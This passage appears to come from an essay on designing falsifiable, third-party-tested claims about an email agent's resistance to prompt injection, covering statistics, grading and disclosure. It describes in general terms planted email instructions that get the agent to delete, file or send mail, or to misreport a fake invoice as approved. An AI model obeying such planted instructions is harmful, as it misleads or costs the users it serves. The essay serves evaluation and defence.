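Tern uses the scenario-level rate because an attacker can keep emailing the same company. The budget of 200 tries matches Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, and is about where the search attack on the twelve published defences usually stopped improving. The program may start from attacks that people have written, which partly makes up for the lack of human attackers. At two minutes per try, people would need 2,000 hours to make all 60,000 tries.

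Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial. Tern's 60,000 tries therefore count as 300 trials. If Tern counted every try as independent, its upper limit would be 0.005%, about 200 times too low.

The result also depends on the attacker's skill, which is why the program has to pass a qualifying test. Kaur calls the reference system a positive control and notes that almost no laboratory reports how often its attacks succeed on one. But a high success rate on a weak system isn't enough. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign shifts the odds by nine to one towards "acceptable". If it succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems instead, a failure would shift the odds by only 1.5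 to one. The laboratory should therefore also report how often the program succeeds against an agent with a good record.

### What counts as success, and who decides

Researchers often use the definition of attack success built into their tools. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

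They then had eight automated graders judge the same 520 responses from the small model Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader, while a human put it at 5.0%. The choice of grader also changed whether Llama-3 looked more or less robust than Llama-2. The human labels came from one person and the models are old, but researchers commonly use these kinds of graders.

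Wan and colleagues distinguish whether a model did what the attacker asked from whether the result could cause harm. Tern counts only the first. If a planted instruction gets Mailhand to file a newsletter in the wrong folder, the attack counts as a success. This makes Tern's result look worse than a harm-based count would, but a program can check whether each attack succeeded without anyone having to judge how harmful the result could be.

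A program that inspects the mailbox is also a safer judge of whether an attack succeeded than a language model that reads transcripts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested several such language-model judges against human labels on responses to attacks, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The paper also found that attacks with many tries can appear to succeed because each try gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one.

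Tern's test is vulnerable to the same problem. With 200 tries per scenario, a grader that wrongly recorded one success in 10,000 tries would make even an invulnerable agent fail the whole test almost 40% of the time. Two people therefore check every recorded success, which takes little work because there should be few of them.

Successes that the grader missed are harder to find. If people read 300 random transcripts of failed tries and found no mistakes, up to 1% of the 60,000 recorded failures, or 600, could still be successes. The laboratory instead deliberately makes the agent perform 300 forbidden actions and counts how many the grader catches. If the grader catches all 300, it probably misses no more than 1% of similar actions.

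The laboratory also needs to know what Mailhand does when nobody attacks it, because Mailhand may anyway delete a message that the attacker wanted deleted. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, handles this by running the same documents without the injection and subtracting the baseline rate. The people who check successful attacks on Mailhand can compare each one with a run without the injection.

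### Zero failures, seven failures and the results in between

A test with zero failures needs at least 299 scenarios to support a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation used for Opus 5's browser test. Tern uses 300 because it is a round number. Tern has to state that the limit is one-sided, because a standard two-sided 95% interval for the same result would reach 1.2%.

Refuting the claim requires a different threshold. At a true rate of 1%, a tester should expect about three failures in 300, so three failures are no evidence against the claim. Six or more failures would happen by chance 8.3% of the time, and seven or more 3.3% of the time. Seven is therefore the lowest count that refutes the claim at the 5% level.

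A result of one to six failures would be inconclusive. Four failures, for example, are compatible with true failure rates from roughly 0.4% to 3.4%. Tern would have to publish the count and could not advertise the test as confirmation.

| True rate | 0 failures: supports the claim | 1 to 6: settles neither | 7 or more: refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% | 0.1% |
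| 1% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 60% | 39% |
| 3% | under 0.1% | 20% | 80% |
| 5% | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

An honest vendor will often fail to get a clean result on this test. If Mailhand's true rate is 0.5%, half of what Tern claims, it will get a clean result only 22% of the time. The test also misses many false claims. If the true rate is 2%, the test refutes Tern's claim only 39% of the time.

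A larger test helps with both problems. One failure in 473 scenarios also supports the 1% claim, as do two in 628. At a true rate of 0.5%, the 628-scenario test would support the claim 39% of the time. But Tern has to choose the size beforehand. If it tested 299 scenarios, saw one failure and then added 174 more, hoping for no others, its chance of wrongly supporting the 1% claim would rise from 5% to 7.6%.

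Showing that failures are rarer takes a much larger test. Kaur calculates that supporting a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, which at 200 tries each is 599,000 runs of the agent. At ten cents a run, Tern's test would cost about $6,000 and the stricter one about $60,000. A customer who can't accept a 1% rate should also ask for a protection that doesn't depend on the model, such as a person who approves every message to a new address.

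Comparing versions is harder still. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 trials per version, so Tern shouldn't advertise Mailhand 3.2 as "twice as robust" as 3.1 based on 300 scenarios.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

These calculations assume that the laboratory draws the 300 scenarios at random from the 3,000. If exactly 30 of the 3,000 (1%) are breakable, the draw will miss all 30 about 4% of the time, no matter how similar those 30 are to one another.

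The calculation would fail if the laboratory picked 30 templates and tested ten variants of each. Suppose 1% of templates are weak and all ten variants of a weak template break together. Then 26% of tests would include at least one weak template, and its variants alone would be enough to refute a true claim. Many tests use variants. For example, *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) reports using about 15,000 prompts to attack a model, which its security team made from 808 originals. That may be a good way to find weaknesses, but the prompts can't be counted as 15,000 independent observations.

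Even a weak resemblance between variants of the same template raises the upper limit. Kaur uses a standard correction that, for ten variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, divides the effective sample size by 1.9. Tern's 300 scenarios would then count as about 158, and the upper limit would rise from 1% to about 1.9%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the published figure.

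The attacker also has to start fresh in each scenario. If it found a trick in scenario 12 and used it in the next 288, the results would no longer be independent. Real attackers reuse their discoveries, so the program may practise on Mailhand 3.2 before the test, using scenarios outside the 3,000. The laboratory then freezes the program, and Tern must also leave Mailhand unchanged during the test.

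No calculation can show that the 3,000 scenarios resemble customers' mailboxes. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, so this doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks, but it is a reason to ask where scenarios come from. The laboratory could base them on a survey of how customers use Mailhand, and publish the survey. The 1% rate would still apply only to those scenarios, so a customer with unusual mail would need a separate test.

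### Users, testers and remedies

The filters cause Mailhand to fail on 15 more tasks per 1,000. Someone who gives it 40 tasks a day would see about three more failures in a working week. The laboratory must measure this increase on the version it attacks, because otherwise Tern could submit strict filters for the security test and looser ones for the usefulness test.

Tern pays the laboratory, which is an obvious conflict of interest. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticises the standard practice, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), accepts part of this argument, writing that third-party assessments can help confirm safety claims and make the methods more independent.

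A fixed fee removes the simplest incentive to please the vendor, but the laboratory may still hope for more work from it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. That would weaken the tie between a vendor and its tester, though a small company like Tern might not qualify.

Tern could also hire several laboratories and publish only the best result. If its true rate were just over 1%, a single test would come out clean about 5% of the time, but at least one of five tests would come out clean 22% of the time. Tern should therefore register each test publicly before it starts and publish every result.

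Tern withdraws the claim after one refuting test but credits customers only if a second laboratory repeats the result. At a true rate of exactly 1%, both tests would refute the claim about once in 900 cases. At 3%, both would refute it 64% of the time, so some customers with a real grievance would get no credit. At 5%, both would almost always refute it. Tern also gives customers the agent's logs.

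### When to test again

Tern retests in three circumstances:

- **After a change:** Tern changes the model, filters, standing instructions or default settings.
- **After three months:** Tern tests again even if Mailhand hasn't changed.
- **After a new class of attack:** someone publishes a technique that the laboratory's program doesn't use and that breaks at least 10% of practice scenarios on the reference agent.

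A change normally requires a test before release. Tern can release an urgent security fix first, but it has to mark the new version as untested and finish the test within 14 days. The old claim still applies after a new version is released, and Tern keeps Mailhand 3.2 available to testers until 30 days after the expiry date, so it can't escape a bad result by issuing version 3.3.

The fixed interval is there because attackers improve, but three months can be too long, as Gray Swan's stronger attacker showed. Tern's last rule is meant for such cases. It sets a 10% threshold so that the two sides don't have to argue about whether a technique is new, and it gives the laboratory 30 days to add the technique and retest. A technique from an excluded class, such as images, can't refute the claim, but Tern still has to warn customers about it.

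Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. With four quarterly tests and one for each of six updates, Tern would run ten tests a year. If its true rate were exactly 1%, there would be a 28% chance that at least one of them would wrongly refute the claim. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance would be about 1%. A vendor that plans to update often should therefore claim a limit well above the rate it expects.

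### Disclosure terms

A Canadian government department recommends giving different details to different audiences. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer, who may need full details of a weakness in order to fix it. Tern's terms follow that division:

- **Public summary:** everyone can read the full claim, the number of scenarios and failures for each surface, and ten sample scenarios that the laboratory will never use in a test.
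- **Sealed test set:** the laboratory keeps the 3,000 scenarios and publishes a digital fingerprint of them before the first test, so that nobody can swap them later. Tern sees a scenario only after the test that used it.
- **Independent access:** registered researchers and customers get test accounts with the normal filters on, and Tern won't suspend them for attacking their own mailboxes. They can also submit an attack program to the laboratory, which runs it on a fresh draw.
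- **Right to publish:** testers can publish their counts 30 days after telling Tern, whatever the result. Tern can ask them to leave out the text of an attack, but not the number of failures.
- **Corrections:** Tern corrects a wrong figure within ten working days of learning about it, and leaves the old figure visible beside the new one.

An outsider who submits a program has to pay for the runs, which would cost about $6,000 at ten cents each. Tern refunds the money if the result refutes the claim. Without such a refund, the right to test would mostly benefit large customers.

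### Comparison with other reporting proposals

Many of these fields come from existing proposals, such as Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards. Kaur offers a template for reporting tests that found no failures, and the Canadian guidance applies to AI evaluations in general.

| Field | Staufer and colleagues | Kaur | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Yes | Model only | Yes |
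| Attacker's access, skill and budget | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| What counts as success | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Grader's errors | No | No | Partly |
| Result with interval | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cost to legitimate users | No | No | No |
| Tester's conflicts of interest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expiry | Yes | No | No |
| Refutation rule | No | Partly | No |
| Remedy | No | No | No |

The last two rows are mostly empty because these proposals cover how to describe a completed test. Tern also makes a prediction, so it has to state what would count against that prediction. Kaur comes closest to requiring this by asking evaluators to fix their decision criteria in advance.

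Current reports often lack even the fields that the proposals share. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, only seven specified the testers' access and resources. Three described how the organisation chose its testers or handled conflicts of interest, and none stated what would make the results obsolete. Only two of the 21 governance frameworks they reviewed call for disclosure of access and resources. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

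Chaudhury also proposes a disclosure standard to address the faults found in that audit. There is less official guidance on attacks. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, covers automated tests of models' capabilities but not of their safeguards.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

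Tern's terms do tell attackers something. Anyone who reads them learns that the laboratory didn't test images, and may try images first.

But an attacker can learn this by sending a few emails, whereas a customer who isn't told may never find out. The terms also contain no working attacks. The Canadian guidance recommends withholding anything that amounts to a step-by-step playbook, while describing the data and the test in general terms. A budget, a success rate and a list of surfaces fit that advice.

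Some details are more dangerous to publish. If Mailhand's filters ignored everything after the first 20,000 words of an attachment, publishing that limit would show attackers where to put an instruction. But hiding it would repeat the problem with qmail's unstated memory limit. Tern should make Mailhand refuse longer attachments so that it can publish the limit safely. If a weakness will take weeks to fix, Tern can delay publishing the details, but it should suspend the affected part of the claim.

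### Will vendors train on the test?

Once a test is public, its contents may end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. The Canadian guidance warns that developers can also use released questions to generate similar ones, so withholding a small part of a test doesn't help much. Kaur wants independent bodies to hold the test sets.

Sealing the scenarios isn't enough for a hosted product, because every test email passes through the vendor's servers. Tern could save the emails and train on them. The laboratory therefore uses each scenario only once. With 3,000 scenarios and 300 per test, it has enough for ten tests, or about a year at Tern's pace, and has to write new ones before they run out. It also runs the tests from ordinary customer accounts, so Tern can't easily recognise them and tighten the filters just for the test.

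Because the scenarios are secret, the public can't inspect them and has to trust the laboratory. The ten samples help a little. A better check is for another laboratory to write its own scenarios from the same published survey. If the two laboratories get very different results, the problem may be in the scenarios rather than in Mailhand, and the comparison would show how much the 1% depends on who wrote the test.

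### Can checkable details crowd out what matters?

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, examine cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying AI companies' claims when outsiders have limited access. They argue that these methods can only turn complicated governance problems into computational ones by relying on unexamined assumptions. Dishonest companies can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the public may trust the verification more than it should.

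Their argument is about loopholes and misplaced trust, but it also suggests a worry that a vendor that has to meet a precise target will focus too narrowly on it. The International Network's guidance describes a similar problem in automated testing, where evaluators may start to favour whatever a machine can score.

Tern's claim has a loophole of this kind. Suppose a planted instruction gets Mailhand to summarise a fake invoice as "approved by your manager", and the user pays it. Mailhand hasn't sent, deleted, filed or changed anything, so the grader records a failed attack. Tern could reach 0 of 300 while its customers lost money to misleading summaries, and it would have little reason to fix the problem.

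Tern can close this loophole by having people judge the summaries, though this makes grading slower and less consistent. Other loopholes will remain, because nobody can list every way in which an email agent might hurt its user. The laboratory should therefore spend part of its time, perhaps a fifth, looking for harms outside the definition. It would describe what it found in words, without a success rate, and Tern would have to publish the description next to the headline. Findings that recur would go into the definition when the claim is renewed.

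Publication alone may not change much. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that rules requiring developers to disclose their training data often don't serve their stated goal, that enforcement is weak, and that disclosure may not change what developers do. Tern's claim has stronger enforcement, because Tern loses money if it fails the test. But the remedy applies only to the 1%, so Tern still has a stronger reason to protect that number than to act on the laboratory's description of misleading summaries. A large customer could reduce this imbalance by making renewal of the contract depend on both the number and Tern's response to the description.
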